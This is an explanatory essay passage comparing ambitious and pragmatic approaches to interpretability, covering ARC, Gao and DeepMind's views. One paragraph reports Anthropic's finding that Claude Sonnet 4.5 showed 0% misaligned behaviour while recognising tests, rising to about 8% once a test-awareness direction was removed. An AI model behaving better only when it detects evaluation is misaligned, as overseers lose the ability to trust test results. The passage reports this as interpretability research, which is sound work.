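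ARC's definition of full understanding also allows an explanation to include facts the model has memorised. The definition limits an explanation's surprise by the amount of optimisation that went into the model, and storing facts took some of that optimisation. A model with more memorised content may therefore need a longer explanation without becoming impossible to explain. One goal in *Returning to ARC* is to separate what a model has learned about the world from its "computational machinery", which would let researchers study the machinery on its own.

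### Inputs that nobody can list

A brute-force proof is infeasible for a language model because it would have to check every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and Mistral gives Large 4's limit as a million tokens.

As with the Max-of-K networks that read 20 numbers, this makes an explanation short compared with a lookup table, but not compared with the network. Researchers can estimate average accuracy by sampling, but they have to decide which prompts to include and which answers are correct, and they may miss rare inputs that matter.

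One commenter on Gao's essay, a mathematician, suggests that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. Attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time, already have this form. If only such local explanations are available, their total length could grow with the variety of inputs, not with the size of the model.

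### Errors across many layers

Structureless error loosened the proven bounds for a transformer with only one layer, and frontier models have many more layers. If the worst-case bound for each layer were 1.5 times too large and these factors multiplied, the bound after 80 layers would be about 10¹⁴ times too large.

The actual errors needn't grow like this. If each layer added an independent random error of the same size and later layers didn't amplify it, the total error after 80 layers would typically be about nine times that of one layer. Experiments with rounding suggest that trained models still work well despite many small errors. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that storing weights in 8 bits had a negligible effect on the factual capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. It also found that small models compressed too far still write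 rare words they can no longer define, so an average can hide losses in rare cases.

The difficulty therefore seems likely to carry over to frontier models for worst-case proofs. It is less clear that it will for mechanistic estimates, although ARC's most elaborate estimates did worse than sampling on random networks with eight hidden layers.

### The case for full understanding

Successes and failures in small networks are both hard to extrapolate, so researchers draw different lessons from them. ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models instead of fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that explaining a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully explain a model with billions.

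ARC also calls explaining its small networks practically a prerequisite for complete explanations of language models, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This doesn't strictly follow, because a language model has more neurons available and might find the second-largest number in a way that is easier to describe. The argument is better as a claim about methods. If a technique can't explain a network with 432 parameters on a task that everyone understands, there is little reason to trust its explanation of a model with a trillion.

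Gao defends the ambitious aim but doesn't require that order of work. He compares studying a model's outputs to debugging a program by printing a few values, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes many wrong assumptions. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

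He considers the recent progress encouraging. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons perform tasks roughly as complex as choosing the right name, and a person can often understand one of these circuits in a day. The models are specially trained, so the comparison with the 2022 circuit isn't direct, but he guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He imagines researchers first building an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model, and then using what they learn to build an interpretable GPT-2.

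Gao acknowledges that complete understanding may be impossible. He also says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter over time.

### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used to aim for complete explanations. Its leader, Neel Nanda, is the lead author of the modular-addition study. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

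Its main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the measured rate rose to about 8%. That direction, a single list of numbers, was enough to show that the test result was misleading, although it explained almost nothing else about the model.

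The team also cites its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into features. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error in their reconstructions of the activations, but found it hard to tell how much this mattered if some error remained. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong.

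*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's shift towards work that researchers can check on today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team is more cautious, saying that complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, but that it can't rule out success with more time and investment and doesn't want such work to stop.

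### Is the dispute about standards or forecasts?

The dispute is partly about what an explanation should do, but people on the same side also disagree about this. Gao and ARC are both on the ambitious side, but Gao wants circuits that people can understand, while ARC would accept an estimate that nobody can read. The DeepMind team judges partial explanations by their usefulness and doesn't claim that they are complete.

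A commenter on Gao's essay challenges the standard itself, arguing that no person could hold all the detail a model has absorbed from the world. The commenter adds that answering even one question with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Giving up certainty makes the goal easier, but it is still hard to reach because some attention heads work against the answer and other parts of a model can compensate when researchers delete one. The commenter also doubts that this easier goal should still be called ambitious.

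Most of the practical disagreement, though, is about how well partial methods will work. The DeepMind team expects them to produce more safety per year of work. Gao expects many of them to break as models change, so he values knowledge that will last. The two sides could agree on the odds of complete success and still choose differently. Christiano, for example, considers ARC's most ambitious goals worth pursuing even though he gives them a low chance of success.

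Some results could change these forecasts. An estimate that matched sampling on the 432-parameter network would strengthen ARC's case, especially if the same method worked on other networks. An interpretable GPT-1 would support Gao's case. The pragmatic case would become stronger if partial methods kept passing their practical tests on new generations of models, and weaker if they repeatedly failed in unexpected ways.

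### Predictions for frontier models

| Prediction | Evidence from the small networks |
|---|---|
| A short, correct statement of an algorithm will often fail to predict a model's mistakes | Supports it: sorting networks that fit the same one-line rule failed on different lists |
| Models with equal scores may need different explanations | Supports it: this happened in both modular addition and sorting |
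| Cheap worst-case proofs will guarantee much less than a model's true accuracy | Supports it: bounds were already loose for one layer |
| Apart from stored facts, an explanation will be much shorter than the weights | Undecided: the answer varies with the task, the network and the yardstick |
| An automatic search will find adequate explanations | Undecided: ARC has not yet demonstrated one on the 432-parameter network |
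| Facts will take up most of a complete explanation | No bearing: the tasks involve almost no facts about the world |
| Partial explanations will be enough to keep advanced AI safe | No bearing: none of the small networks poses a comparable risk |
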